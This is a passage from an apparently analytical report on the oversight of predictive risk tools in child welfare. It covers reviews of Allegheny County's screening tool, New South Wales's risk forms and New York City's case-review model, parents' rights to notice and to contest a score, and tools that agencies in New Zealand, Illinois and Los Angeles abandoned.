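This last argument is the weakest, because it relies on the county's description of an investigation as help. An investigation can also end with a child in foster care, and a parent who knows that may see little difference between the two kinds of visit. Dare and Gambrill worked from two papers by the developers and could not learn from them how families experience investigations.

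The same reliance affected their claim that predictive models make fewer errors than any alternative. The county later corrected the first AFST's inflated AUC to 70 percent, and nobody could have found that error by reading the papers for ethical problems.

They approved the tool on condition that the county train staff, restrict who could see scores, keep monitoring the tool and offer services that work. Identifying more risk without effective services, like diagnosing more asthma without an effective treatment, does little good. They also warned the county not to treat the tool as a chance to cut child protection budgets. In its published reply, also titled *Ethical Analysis* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with their conclusions and singled out their view that not using the most accurate measure of risk would itself raise "significant ethical issues".

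### The objection that the county chose its reviewers

Allegheny County picked the reviewers and wrote the questions, so it is reasonable to ask whether it picked people likely to approve. Dare had already argued in 2013 that predictive models in child protection could meet the World Health Organization's principles for screening programmes. The county also lists the ethicists' universities, Auckland and Berkeley, among the four whose researchers won the contract to build the tool, although neither ethicist is on its list of the development team. None of this makes their reasoning wrong, but a county that wants a rigorous review should hire at least one person who has expressed doubts about such models in print, and should publish every reviewer's ties to the developers.

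In response, the county points to its competitive bids, its separate contracts for building and evaluating tools, and its publication of the reports along with its own replies. It chose different ethicists for its next model, Hello Baby, which is used to direct help to families with infants. Michael Veale of University College London and Deborah Daro of Chapin Hall, a research centre at the University of Chicago, reviewed that model, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020).

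Hornby Zeller reported that only half the screeners were confident in the tool's accuracy, and the county published that finding, which is a good answer to the suspicion that hired evaluators hide bad news. A published reply is still only one side of an argument. After the county rebutted Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, Eubanks (2018) complained that the rebuttal mischaracterised the book.

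The procedure does less to address the agency's choice of questions. When reporters asked about disability-related data in the AFST, the county replied that it was "not aware of any concerns" about those variables from past evaluations or community feedback, according to WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). But the county's summary of the questions it had asked Stanford covers accuracy, consistency, disparities, the number of reports and workload, and does not mention disability. Evaluators seldom raise concerns about subjects they weren't asked to study. An agency could reduce this problem by letting parents' lawyers, staff and disability groups add questions before it signs the contract.

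In its 2024 research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services used three studies to make its case on race and left the ACLU's critical audit out of that discussion. The county had paid for the Stanford evaluation, and the Larimer trial tested a model by the AFST's developers. Nobody commissioned the third study, by Rittenhouse and colleagues, but two of the researchers built the AFST and still work with the county on other projects. The three studies are worth reading, but they are less independent of one another than they appear.

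### Outsiders who used the county's data

Allegheny also gave data to researchers it had not hired. A team at Carnegie Mellon University calculated that from August 2016 to May 2018 the AFST's scores would have put 32.5 percent of Black children reported for neglect in the mandatory investigation group, compared with 20.8 percent of white children. Pulitzer Center's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), an Associated Press investigation, reports that Erin Dalton, then the county's human services director, did not dispute the figures but called the scenario hypothetical, since staff always make the decision. The county also objected that the data were old. The researchers repeated the analysis with newer data and reached many of the same conclusions.

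During this exchange the county gave the AP an unpublished analysis in which the tool's developers found no statistically significant effect on the racial gap in investigations. Rittenhouse and colleagues later reported that the gap had narrowed. Different data or methods could explain the difference, but someone who read only the later study would not know about the earlier result. An agency can prevent this by publishing a plan for each analysis in advance and then releasing the result, whatever it is.

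Researchers who depend on an agency for next year's data have a reason to stay on good terms with it. A data agreement should therefore fix the period of access and let the agency check a draft only for details that could identify a family.

Advocacy groups and reporters don't have to protect that kind of relationship. The ACLU carried out its audit with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, and the MacArthur Foundation funds both. The two groups examined the disability data, which was not on the county's own list of questions. An advocacy group has a cause to advance, so the parts of its work that others can reproduce, such as retraining the model without certain records, deserve more weight.

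The AP obtained lists of the variables in several agencies' models, some marked "CONFIDENTIAL", according to Youth Today. It also got Allegheny to confirm that, for more than two years, the AFST had sometimes displayed wrong scores. But reporters could not identify any family the tool had flagged, because family court records are sealed and parents do not learn their scores.

### The Pittsburgh task force

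The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms formed in 2020 to study how local governments in the region use algorithms. The University of Pittsburgh hosted it, and the Heinz Endowments and the Hillman Foundation paid for it. Its 21 members included academics, a paediatrician, community leaders and a lawyer from the ACLU of Pennsylvania. Dalton and other officials sat on a separate advisory panel and did not sign the report.

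This arrangement kept officials from approving the conclusions, but some members had prior involvement with the AFST. One had helped the county choose the team that built it, and another, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, had published research on it. Such people know the subject best, and a task force in one city would struggle without them.

The task force praised the county for developing the tool in public and recommended that other local agencies obtain the same three reviews for high-risk systems: an ethics review, a process review and an impact evaluation. It contrasted the AFST with a Pittsburgh police model that predicted where crime would occur. The task force knew of no external review of that model and no effort to consult the public before the police used it. It urged the city to keep the program suspended.

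The task force's recommendations are not binding, as Smart Cities Dive reported when the group formed. The task force did not audit any system, and it repeated without testing Stanford's finding that racial gaps in case openings had narrowed. A county that cites both Stanford and the task force as evidence that its tool is fair is therefore citing the same evidence twice.

### The Justice Department's inquiry

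In autumn 2022 several people filed civil rights complaints with the US Justice Department, arguing that the AFST could discriminate against families with disabilities. Two of the AP's sources said the department's lawyers had urged them to file and cited the AP's earlier reporting. Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, filed a complaint in October for a father who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. When the AP reported the department's inquiry in January 2023, the department declined to comment and the county said it had not heard from the department.

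Frank later said the department had formally opened an investigation in February 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* The department again declined to comment, so the public evidence for a formal investigation comes from Frank, a lawyer who represents complainants.

The legal question is whether the AFST violates the Americans with Disabilities Act, which bars state and local governments from discriminating on the basis of disability. Critics argue that behavioural health records act as a proxy for disability and count it against parents. Putnam-Hornstein replied that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, paper or computerised, that ignores parents' mental health and substance use. If she is right, a ruling against the AFST could also affect the points-based forms that most states use.

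Investigators with legal powers could also settle some factual disputes. Frank says that two of her clients, Andrew and Lauren Hackney, heard from a caseworker that "the machine" had labelled them high-risk. The county says that caseworkers never see the score. Investigators could use the log of who opened the score to help establish which account is right.

By early December 2026, no finding, settlement or notice of closure had become public. The inquiry may still be open, or the department may have dropped it without an announcement. An agency with a similar tool can't treat the lack of a public outcome as approval.

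A judge can demand answers sooner, but only about the family in court. Frank recalled a judge who insisted on knowing a family's score, and said the county resisted because it did not want the score to influence the proceedings. A judge could not tell how often the tool is wrong even from all the scores in one case.

### Thirteen years without an independent review in New South Wales

New South Wales had a parliamentary committee, a major inquiry and a state auditor all examining its child protection system, and still never got an independent review of its SDM tools. The Audit Office of New South Wales set out the history on 6 June 2024:

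| Date | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | The state bought the tools, and the supplier strongly recommended a review every two to five years | The department did not review them for ten years |
| March 2017 | A parliamentary committee recommended an independent review to make assessments more objective | The government agreed in September and assigned the work to a wider reform, which never reviewed the tools |
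| October 2019 | *Family is Culture*, an Aboriginal-led inquiry, recommended an independent review in partnership with Aboriginal communities | The government accepted, but no independent review took place |
| 2021 | The department began an internal review | AbSec, the peak body for Aboriginal children's organisations, withdrew in 2022 |
| March 2023 | Executives discussed how to present revised tools, given "the likelihood of civil claims against the department" | The department still did not count the families affected |
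| February 2024 | The department announced that it would design a new approach with Aboriginal organisations | The plan did not include an independent review of the old tools |

The department had reason for concern well before the audit. In November 2021 its senior executives received figures showing that caseworkers had given a high or very high risk rating to 81 percent of the Aboriginal children and 59 percent of the other children they saw. Aboriginal children were also almost twice as likely to get an "unsafe" result in the safety assessment.

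These figures alone do not prove that the risk form was biased. Within 12 months of the department closing their case, 62 percent of Aboriginal children were reported again, compared with 45 percent of other children. Aboriginal children were about 1.4 times as likely both to get a high rating and to be reported again. The form may have been predicting further contact with the department, as its designers intended, but heavier surveillance of Aboriginal families may explain some of the new reports. An independent reviewer would have had to separate these explanations by reading case files and checking outcome data from outside the department.

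That would have been harder because the department kept no data on how often caseworkers raised a family's risk level above the form's result. As a result, nobody can tell how much of the 81 percent came from the form's points and how much from caseworkers who overrode them.

According to the Audit Office, the department had itself identified that the tools led to a disproportionate number of Aboriginal children being "unnecessarily taken into care". The most serious gap is that it had not found out how many children this had happened to, or done anything to put it right. Counting them would mean reading files, because no single score decided a removal. That is slow but feasible, since *Family is Culture* had already reviewed the cases of 1,044 Aboriginal children who entered care in a single year.

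Families could not force a review either. Neither the Children's Court nor the state's administrative tribunal had the power to review decisions that caseworkers made with the tools. The NSW Ombudsman could investigate complaints about the tools but had never done so, and its recommendations would not have bound the department.

Unlike a hired evaluator, the Audit Office had the right to examine both the department and the charities it funds, and it reported directly to Parliament. But it did not carry out the missing review. It recommended, for the third time in seven years, that the government commission one, and said the review should identify how many Aboriginal children had entered care unnecessarily because of the tools. It gave the department until June 2025. The government had accepted the recommendations of 2017 and 2019, and Brennan (2024) reported in *'Inefficient, ineffective,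 and unsustainable'* that it would accept all of this audit's recommendations, at least in principle.

### Why an accepted recommendation can lead nowhere

A minister who accepts a recommendation gets credit immediately but may never have to carry it out. In 2017 the New South Wales government placed the review inside Their Futures Matter, a four-year, whole-of-government reform. This made a specific task with a clear end point a small part of a very large programme. The programme did not complete the task, and no named official was responsible for delivering it.

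The job also competed with many others, because twelve major reviews of child protection had produced more than 200 recommendations in a decade. In four years, the department completed only 12 of the 105 system-wide recommendations in *Family is Culture* for which it was responsible. Yet it reported carrying out all 3,018 of the inquiry's recommendations about individual children. Those were probably easier to finish, because each concerned a single case and somebody could check whether a caseworker had acted.

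The department also had a financial reason to delay. A review that counted children whom caseworkers had removed unnecessarily would give their families evidence for a lawsuit. The executives' discussion of civil claims does not prove that the risk of lawsuits is why no review took place, but it does make the department a poor choice to commission one. The department also lost nothing by waiting, because staff kept using the tools.

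Four duties would have made this much harder. The first is a deadline for review, with a named person responsible for it, preferably outside the department. The supplier's advice in 2011 implied a review by 2016 at the latest. If the contract or a regulation had made that a binding deadline and required the state auditor to choose the reviewer, the first review would have been due before the parliamentary committee had to ask for one.

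The reviewer should also have to publish the results by a fixed date, removing only details that identify families. Otherwise an agency can commission a review and withhold it, or replace it with an internal exercise on a more comfortable subject. In 2021 the department conducted an internal review to make assessments better and more consistent. That is a useful aim, but Aboriginal families could not have learned from a revised form whether the old one had treated them unfairly.

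A required response should then state, for each recommendation, whether the agency accepts it, who will do the work and when it will be finished. "Accepted in principle" should not count as a response unless the agency explains what it will do. Somebody outside the agency also has to check its progress later. The California State Auditor did this with Los Angeles County, publishing the department's progress on supervisor numbers more than two years after the audit.

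The strongest duty is default suspension, under which an agency that has no independent review by the deadline loses permission to use the tool until one appears. An official who wants more time has to ask for it publicly, give reasons and accept a new date. This gives the people who can end a delay a reason to do so. Under this rule, New South Wales would have had to justify keeping its risk form in 2016, and again each time an extension ran out.

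After an agency suspends a tool, staff still have to make decisions the next morning, so the agency should write and test a fallback procedure long before the deadline. The rule should let the agency suspend one tool at a time. New South Wales, for example, could have stopped adding up risk points while keeping the checklist for immediate danger. An agency facing a deadline may also buy a quick, friendly review to keep its tool running, so somebody else should choose the reviewer.

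## Public input, notice and the right to contest a score

A reviewer can count a tool's errors without meeting the families it scored, but a parent may know things the reviewer doesn't, such as whether a record is about her. Agencies tend to describe everything they do for these families as "transparency" or "engagement", but those labels cover four different things.

A county that scores every hotline report can involve parents in several ways. It can publish a page stating that it uses a tool, invite parents to a meeting to ask what they think, or give a parents' organisation a binding vote on whether to use the tool at all. It can also show a mother her own family's score and the records behind it, and let her challenge them. Without that last step, she may be unable to discover that the county has confused her with someone else, even if its web page is clear and its meetings are well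 attended. Applicants for the 2026 federal grants are asked to engage the community, but each can decide how much power to share.

### What people say when someone asks them

For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops with 83 people, including agency staff, service providers and families who had dealt with child welfare agencies. The researchers were working with an agency that wanted a predictive risk model, and they asked participants about scenarios involving particular design choices. People who distrusted the existing system were uncomfortable with adding an algorithm to it. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) lists other worries participants had, including bias, missing context and the effect on caseworkers' decisions. Brown and colleagues recommended more openness and better communication.

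Two of those researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, also built the AFST. Workshop participants were not asked whether the agency should have a model at all.

In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe seven online workshops they ran independently of any agency. The 35 participants were mostly parents and caseworkers, and most were Black or Latina women in New York or California. Each workshop began with ten minutes on how the models work, followed by an hour of discussion. Everyone then wrote down at least four ideas for changing the models or the system.

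Of the 32 survey respondents, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes and only five agreed. Twenty-six did not trust child welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did. A mother who had lost a child to foster care said that parents already fight the agency and "now you're gonna have to fight this computer system".

Participants had several demands in case agencies kept the models anyway:

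- strict rules on what an agency may do with a model and its data
- regular evaluation before and after launch, especially for racial bias
- a real role for affected families in decisions about policy and technology
- no demographic facts or postcodes among the inputs, which ten people asked for

They also wanted to use the data to evaluate the agencies. The head of a private agency, who had grown up in foster care, argued that a family with six past cases is a family the system failed to help six times. On this view, the records measure the agency's performance, and using them in a model as facts about the parents is a mistake.

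Many participants wanted no predictive tool. They preferred smaller caseloads, better-trained workers, changes in the law and money paid directly to families. Some suggested points-based checklists instead, but others replied that workers manipulate those too. People's views on the tools did not simply follow from their views on the child welfare system. In one workshop, all four participants worked in child welfare and wanted to abolish the system and start again, yet two of them saw a place for the tools. One parent wanted a reformed system with no models.

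The researchers found participants through their own contacts and a parents' organisation, and few had been in foster care themselves, so 19 out of 32 is not a reliable estimate of the share of families who object. The workshops are much better evidence of why people object, and they suggest that a consultation confined to design choices will miss the main reason. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that agencies should not use these models at all. The workshops can't support that conclusion on their own, because they can't show whether the models make children safer. The Larimer trial gives some evidence that they do, but it measured hospital visits, and fewer visits would not resolve a parent's objection to surveillance.

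Stapleton and colleagues admit that because they worked without an agency, no agency had any reason to listen. They place both studies on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder", which ranks public participation by how much power people get. Asking for opinions on details late in a project is near the bottom. Letting people negotiate what the project is for, or whether it happens, is higher up. One way to do that is to require by law that elected representatives approve any new surveillance technology. Sometimes people take this power without being invited, as in St. Paul, Minnesota, where parents and teachers organised and blocked a model meant to predict which children would end up in the juvenile justice system.

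### What changed in Allegheny County after the public meetings

Allegheny County held public meetings while it was developing the AFST, and it has published far more about its model than most agencies. Critics can argue about particular variables because the county released the documentation.

It is harder to show that the meetings changed the tool. The county made its largest changes in 2018, when it dropped the model that predicted new reports and stopped using public benefits records. The developers attributed both changes mainly to how the model and its data had performed, and no parents' group had a vote on them.

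The county still scores a reported parent without telling her, she cannot opt out, and the investigator who comes to her door has not seen the score. The county later said that community feedback had raised no concerns about disability-related data, but people at a meeting could not object to variables they had never heard of. An agency that wants to cite a lack of objections should first show people a plain-language list of the inputs.

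### Why AbSec left the review in New South Wales

AbSec, the peak Aboriginal children's organisation, joined the department's internal review of its SDM tools in 2021, although *Family is Culture* had called for an independent one. AbSec withdrew in 2022 over the lack of a co-design process, according to the Audit Office of New South Wales. AbSec separately asked the department to abandon the tools.

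The department carried on after AbSec gave up its seat, and expected to introduce revised tools from early 2024. This suggests that the department had been consulting AbSec rather than sharing authority with it. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples sets a stricter standard, calling on governments to consult in good faith *in order to obtain* free, prior and informed consent before they adopt measures that may affect Indigenous peoples.

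In February 2024, AbSec (2024) criticised the state for still relying on SDM when Queensland had already dropped a similar tool as racially biased. That month, according to the Audit Office of New South Wales, the head of the department promised to make AbSec and the Aboriginal Legal Service formal partners in designing, implementing and evaluating a different way of assessing families. The evaluation role matters most because it would let the two organisations say publicly if the new approach has failed.

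The offer still had limits. The NSW Ombudsman found that the department had already decided in August 2023 to retire the risk form, so the partners became involved only after that decision. The plan also did nothing for families the old tools had already affected.

A partnership can also be judged by whether the partners share information. The supplier had studied the risk form for the department in 2013, but the public did not learn that the study existed until January 2024, and it was still unpublished in February 2026. If AbSec did not have the study in 2021, it was helping to review the form without one of the main pieces of evidence about it.

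AbSec does not seem to regard the partnership as enough. In response to the Ombudsman's 2026 report, it said tools and practices that disadvantage Aboriginal children deepen their over-representation, and called for an independent commission to oversee child safety decisions. An agency that intends to share authority should put in writing what its partner can see, what it can block and what happens to the project if the partner leaves. If the project would continue unchanged, the agency should call the arrangement consultation.

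### New York City's model for choosing cases to review

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) had officially disclosed its model years before many of the people it affected heard of it. ACS built its first models in-house with university consultants after the deaths of two children, according to Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*. The model that predicts severe harm has been running since May 2018 and appeared in the city's first list of automated tools. *Calculating the Souls of Black Folk* (Abdurahman, 2021), a law journal article, attacked the agency's predictive analytics.

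Several lawyers, advocates and parents first learned of the algorithm used by New York City's Administration for Children's Services from a reporter working on The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025). The reporter had obtained the agency's internal technical audit through a public records request.

According to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the model estimates on the tenth day of an investigation how likely ACS is to substantiate physical or sexual abuse of each child in the next 24 months. A case's score is the highest estimate for any child in it. A quality assurance unit then reviews the highest-ranked cases, about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year.

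ACS presents this as a way to use scarce reviewers, which is reasonable, since a unit that can read six percent of the files needs some way to choose them. The internal audit found that the model was better than older rules, such as whether the child was under one, at picking out past cases that ended in harm. A spokesperson, Marisa Kaufman, told The Markup that no predictive tool is entirely free of bias, that ACS checks performance by race, and that staff make every decision about a family. An extra review could also help some parents, if the reviewer notices that an investigator skipped an interview that would have cleared them.

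Critics object first to the tool's 279 variables, which included the family's community district, the mother's age, the caretaker's mental health, and the number and length of calls about the child. Jasmine Mitchell, a mother in Brooklyn, remains in the database after two investigations, both unfounded. Jenna Lauter of the New York Civil Liberties Union argued that ACS watches some neighbourhoods more closely than others, which skews the data the tool learns from. People report Black families to ACS at seven times the rate of white families, and the internal audit acknowledged that geography may partly stand in for race.

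Critics also doubt that a review is as mild as ACS suggests. The agency wrote that the tool only selects cases for review and does not support decisions about services or other interventions. But according to Kaufman, reviewers can direct investigators to interview relatives and other contacts, refer the family to services or consult the agency's lawyers. A parent would experience some of that as more investigation. According to the internal audit, predictions of severe harm for the selected cases are more likely to be wrong than right, because such harm is rare.

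The weakest part of ACS's defence is that it has not studied how the extra review affects families, including whether it leads to more removals. An experiment to find out is probably feasible, though Kaufman said it was not. ACS could take the 1,000 cases closest to the cut-off, give a random half the extra review and compare outcomes. Severe harm may be too rare for a quick answer, but ACS would soon learn whether reviews lead to more home visits or court cases.

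### What the city's list leaves out

The entry in the city's list describes the model's inputs as administrative data about past and current child welfare involvement. It does not mention neighbourhood, the mother's age or mental health, the facts that angered parents when they heard about them. Defector's complaint that the disclosures lack detail about training data was slightly overstated, since they give dates and record counts. But they do not name the variables, which would matter much more to a parent.

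ACS retrained the model in 2025 on about 815,000 records from 2012 to 2022. It also extended the model to families on its CARES track, which offers assessment and support instead of a standard investigation. The Markup's documents describe an earlier version, so the public does not know which of the 279 variables are still in use.

Even a short entry can help a reader who knows what to look for. According to the previous edition, New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025), ACS had tested the older version on later investigations than those it was trained on. ACS tested the new version on a fifth of the records from the same years as the training data, which is weaker evidence of how the model will perform on next year's families. For two of its other models, ACS wrote that no family appears in both the training and the test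 records, but it gave no such assurance for this model. Mixing siblings across the two sets led the AFST's developers to overstate their model's accuracy.

The city has asked the public for views on the list itself. In summer 2025 officials held four sessions in Queens libraries, with 10 to 30 people at each. They then added questions to the form that agencies fill in, asking how independently each tool operates and how often staff use it. This responded to the public but did not change the tools. Meanwhile, the number of tools listed for ACS rose from four to six. Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) reported in July that critics still considered the list imperfect.

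In November 2025 the New York City Council (2025) passed a bill to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability that can analyse agencies' tools and take corrective action. A companion bill requires the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before launch. The summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024) also describes a public platform for comments and a procedure for complaints. ACS's model started in 2018, so the office's review of existing tools would matter more for ACS than assessment before launch. A complaints procedure will be of little use to parents who don't know that a model selected their case.

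### Why families rarely learn their score

ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or caseworkers when the model flags a case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, said the evidence ACS hands over contains no sign that it used such a tool. One would expect this, because ACS does not give the scores to investigators or even to the reviewers.

Hiding the score from staff keeps it from swaying investigators, but this is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If the unit selects the cases with the highest scores, a reviewer knows that any case on the list scored high, and an investigator who hears from the unit can guess. The family is less able than either of them to work this out.

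Agencies have some good reasons to be cautious about disclosing scores. If a hotline screens out a report, a letter about the score would tell the parents that somebody had reported them. They might guess who, and a violent parent might punish the child. A score is also easy to misread in court. In the earlier example, three quarters of high ratings went to children who stayed at home, but a judge who sees "20 out of 20" may conclude that the parent is dangerous. Allegheny County made a version of this argument when it resisted a judge's request for a family's score.

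Manipulation is less of a concern with parents than with staff, because a screener can leave a relative off a report but a parent cannot edit the county's jail records. A parent might still avoid public treatment for depression if she knew it could count against her, which would be a serious harm. Reconsidering the variable is a better answer than keeping it secret, since rumours about it would have the same effect.

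The main argument for disclosure is that only the family can spot some errors. The mother of four would know if one of the three earlier reports concerned another woman with the same name. She would also know that she has been sober for five years, which an old treatment record does not show. A lawyer who sees many such files might notice the same error in several and realise that the software is causing it.

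These arguments support different rules at different stages. Once an investigator has contacted a family, the parents know about the report, so the agency loses little by telling them that it used a tool and which records affected the score. It should withhold only details that could identify the caller or put a child at risk. In a court case, the parent's lawyer should get the score, the model's version and an explanation of what the model predicts, but the agency should not be allowed to offer the score as evidence against the parent. For screened-out reports, a general public notice may be the most the agency can safely provide.

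New York's Digital Fairness Act, a state bill that the New York Civil Liberties Union was supporting in 2025, would require agencies to tell people when they use an automated tool on them and to let them contest the decision.

ACS could easily start giving families notice with one of its models. Since February 2025, the agency has used it to score children about 100 days after their family begins preventive services, to help senior staff decide which planning conferences a Child and Family Specialist should attend. ACS lists "Supporting Family Voice in Decision-Making" among the model's purposes. The family attends the conference, so the specialist could explain why she is there.

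### Notice and opt-out in Hello Baby

Allegheny County tells new parents about Hello Baby, its programme of help for families with infants, and lets them opt out of the scoring or refuse the help. Parents reported to the child welfare hotline cannot opt out of scoring by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST).

The opt-out rules differ for good reason. If parents could opt out of a hotline score, a parent who was hurting a child could do so, and the county would still have to decide what to do about the report. Hello Baby involves no allegation, and a family that opts out mainly risks missing an offer of help. But this does not explain why families receive no individual notice of the AFST, since an agency can tell people about a score they have no right to refuse.

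An opt-out is also weaker than consent. The county scores parents who do nothing, and parents of a newborn receive so many leaflets that they can easily miss one. A low refusal rate would therefore be weak evidence that parents approve. Asking everyone to opt in would make consent clearer, but it would probably miss isolated families who never answer letters, and the programme exists partly to reach them. A nurse or home visitor could explain the scoring in person and record the answer, which would cost more but better show whether parents agree.

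Parents also need to believe that refusing is safe. Kiara Harris, a New York mother who came to the attention of ACS because of domestic violence, told Defector that she accepted preventive services because she feared she might lose her child if she refused. She had hoped to get diapers, but the services brought unannounced visits. Several of Stapleton's participants had the same fear about using predictive models to allocate services. An agency should promise in writing not to treat an opt-out as a warning sign, and its systems should hide refusals from hotline staff.

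### How a family can challenge a decision

In New South Wales, neither the Children's Court nor the civil tribunal could review how caseworkers used the SDM tools, so families could only complain. Aboriginal people made 421 complaints to the department between 2018 and 2022, but the department did not consistently record how many concerned the tools. They made another 846 complaints to the Ombudsman about the department's child protection services.

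The NSW Ombudsman's *Review of the DCJ Complaint System* (2024) recommended that the NSW Department of Communities and Justice (DCJ) start with a plan for reforming the whole system. In its *DCJ response to NSW Ombudsman review of DCJ's complaints process* (2024), the department promised to make complaint handling more independent and to explore a formal internal review process, but this does not yet give parents a review process they can use.

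Between 2017 and September 2024, a parent in New South Wales who asked why the department thought her child needed protection might have found only a risk rating on file. The department's case system had no field for recording a decision that a child was in need of care and protection, or the reasons for it. Caseworkers treated a high risk rating as the decision, and the department told the NSW Ombudsman that in this sense the decision "has been automated". In a survey of managers, 32 of 123 said that an SDM tool usually made the decision.

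The Ombudsman's view of the law suggests an argument that such a parent could make. The legislation requires a person to form an opinion, so an official who merely copies the form's result may not have made a valid decision. This could be easier to argue than a claim that an item deserved one point instead of two, though a lawyer would still need to find a court with the power to hear it.

An agency building a proper remedy should expect several kinds of complaint, because no single office can settle all of them:

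| What the parent claims | Who should check | What should follow if she is right |
|---|---|---|
| A record is wrong or belongs to someone else | Staff who manage the source records | Correct the record, run the score again and reconsider the decision |
| The records are right but the score is not | A technician, with an outside auditor available | Fix the fault and find other families it affected |
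| The score is right but misleading about this family | A supervisor who took no part in the first decision | Make a new decision, with written reasons |
| The tool treats a whole group unfairly | A court, regulator or civil rights agency | Change or suspend the tool for everyone |

The deadline for reviewing a contested score should depend on the decision the score informed. A review after a child's removal should take days, because a parent whose child is in care cannot wait six months for a database correction. The child should not automatically return home during the review, since a caseworker may have seen an injury that has nothing to do with the score. The reviewer should set the score aside and ask whether the remaining evidence justifies keeping the child in care.

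## Tools that agencies stopped using, and why

A parent who wins a challenge changes the decision about her own family, but some tools have faults that correcting one decision can't fix. Agencies in New Zealand, the United States, England and Australia gave up at least six tools or planned tools between 2015 and 2022. Critics often believed the reason was different from the one the agency gave in public.

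### New Zealand's plan to score newborns

In 2012 New Zealand's government announced that it would explore predictive risk modelling to find children in danger of abuse or neglect. A team at the University of Auckland, including Rhema Vaithianathan, built a model to score children under two whose parents claimed public benefits. Families of children with high scores would get help at home. The plan later grew to cover all newborns.

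The government published the model, so outsiders could examine it. According to *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study of automated systems that governments paused or cancelled, academics objected that the model would produce too many false alarms and that the facts it weighted most heavily were proxies for poverty. They argued that closer attention to poor families would then generate more records about them. The study also reports criticism from the social workers' association and the Green Party. In his 2013 ethics review, Tim Dare had called the concerns significant but thought the government could deal with many of them.

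In 2015 a new Minister for Social Development, Anne Tolley, stopped the work shortly before an observational study was due to begin. She told the press that children were "not lab-rats". In such a study, researchers normally score children and wait to see which of them come to harm, without acting on the scores. This is one of the safest ways to test a model at a hotline, because staff still assess every reported child. But with newborns, officials might have been the only people who suspected that a child was in danger, and they would have done nothing.

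Neil Ballantyne, a New Zealand researcher who studied the episode, calls the minister's intervention a political decision. He suspects there was a wider objection, that the state would have intervened in families unknown to social services and that over half of those interventions would have been mistaken, but he says nobody can be certain of the detailed reasons. Some of the developers went on to build the AFST in Pittsburgh.

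### Near-certain warnings in Illinois

George Sheldon, who became head of the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services with a brief to reduce child deaths, introduced a tool called Rapid Safety Feedback in 2015. The non-profit Eckerd Connects had developed it while running child welfare services in Hillsborough County, Florida, according to The Chronicle of Social Change. Each night the state's case system sent its data to Mindshare, Eckerd's commercial partner. By morning, every child named in a hotline allegation had a score from 1 to 100 for the risk of death or severe injury in the next two years. Eckerd intended supervisors to use the scores to choose cases for urgent review, and said front-line caseworkers should never see them.

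The Chicago Tribune obtained the results under public records law. More than 4,100 children scored 90 percent or higher, and 369 children under nine scored 100 percent, according to the extract in Capitol Fax's *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program* (2017). If those scores had been accurate probabilities, about 3,700 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered severe injuries within two years. Comparing that total with the state's own counts from earlier years should have exposed the problem before launch.

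The scores more likely measured how closely a case resembled past cases in which children had died or suffered severe maltreatment. Eckerd Connects explained that its model looked for the fact patterns of those past cases in current ones. A family can match those patterns closely and still be very unlikely to kill a child, because most families who match them never do. But child care agencies received alerts saying that two children, aged one and four, had a "99% probability" of serious harm or death. Eckerd later said it regretted the wording.

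The tool also failed to flag some children who died. Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old, was found dead under a couch in April 2017. The department had conducted at least ten investigations, but she had never received a high-risk score. The department's case system had many data entry errors in her records and those of another child who died, and it did not link investigations of siblings or of other adults in the same home.

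Eckerd defended its model, arguing that accurate data would have produced different results. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) attributed the failure to errors on both sides. Missing links between records could well explain a low score for a child with a long family history, but they are a poor explanation for the hundreds of children given a 100 percent chance of death or serious injury, since a model with less of a family's history should usually predict less risk.

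In December 2017 a new director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much". Others also cited the contract. The state's inspector general had found that the department awarded it without competition and wrongly processed it as a grant. Sheldon had resigned that May. Walker's stated reason fits the evidence, but she probably also found it easier to cancel a predecessor's project than Sheldon would have found it to cancel his own. Tolley had also inherited the plan she stopped.

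The Associated Press (2017) reported that the Illinois department then wanted to change how it linked investigations and was considering a change in the law so that it could keep records of past unproven allegations. Better links between investigations would help caseworkers whether or not they used a model.

### False alarms in Los Angeles County

Los Angeles County's child welfare department and the software company SAS built Project AURA to score the likelihood of a "tragic outcome" for a child. The county tested the tool on past reports, so its errors affected no family. The test ended in October 2014. The results became public in May 2017, when the county's Office of Child Protection reported to the board of supervisors. The board had asked for a review of risk tools after an eleven-year-old boy, Yonatan, died in August 2016.

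*Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics in Assessing Safety* (Nash, 2017) reported that AURA had correctly flagged 171 children and wrongly flagged 3,829. Michael Nash, a retired judge who ran the office, objected that the department could not respond effectively to so many false alarms. He also objected that SAS's model was a "black box", because nobody outside the company could see how each fact affected a score. The department had stopped pursuing AURA.

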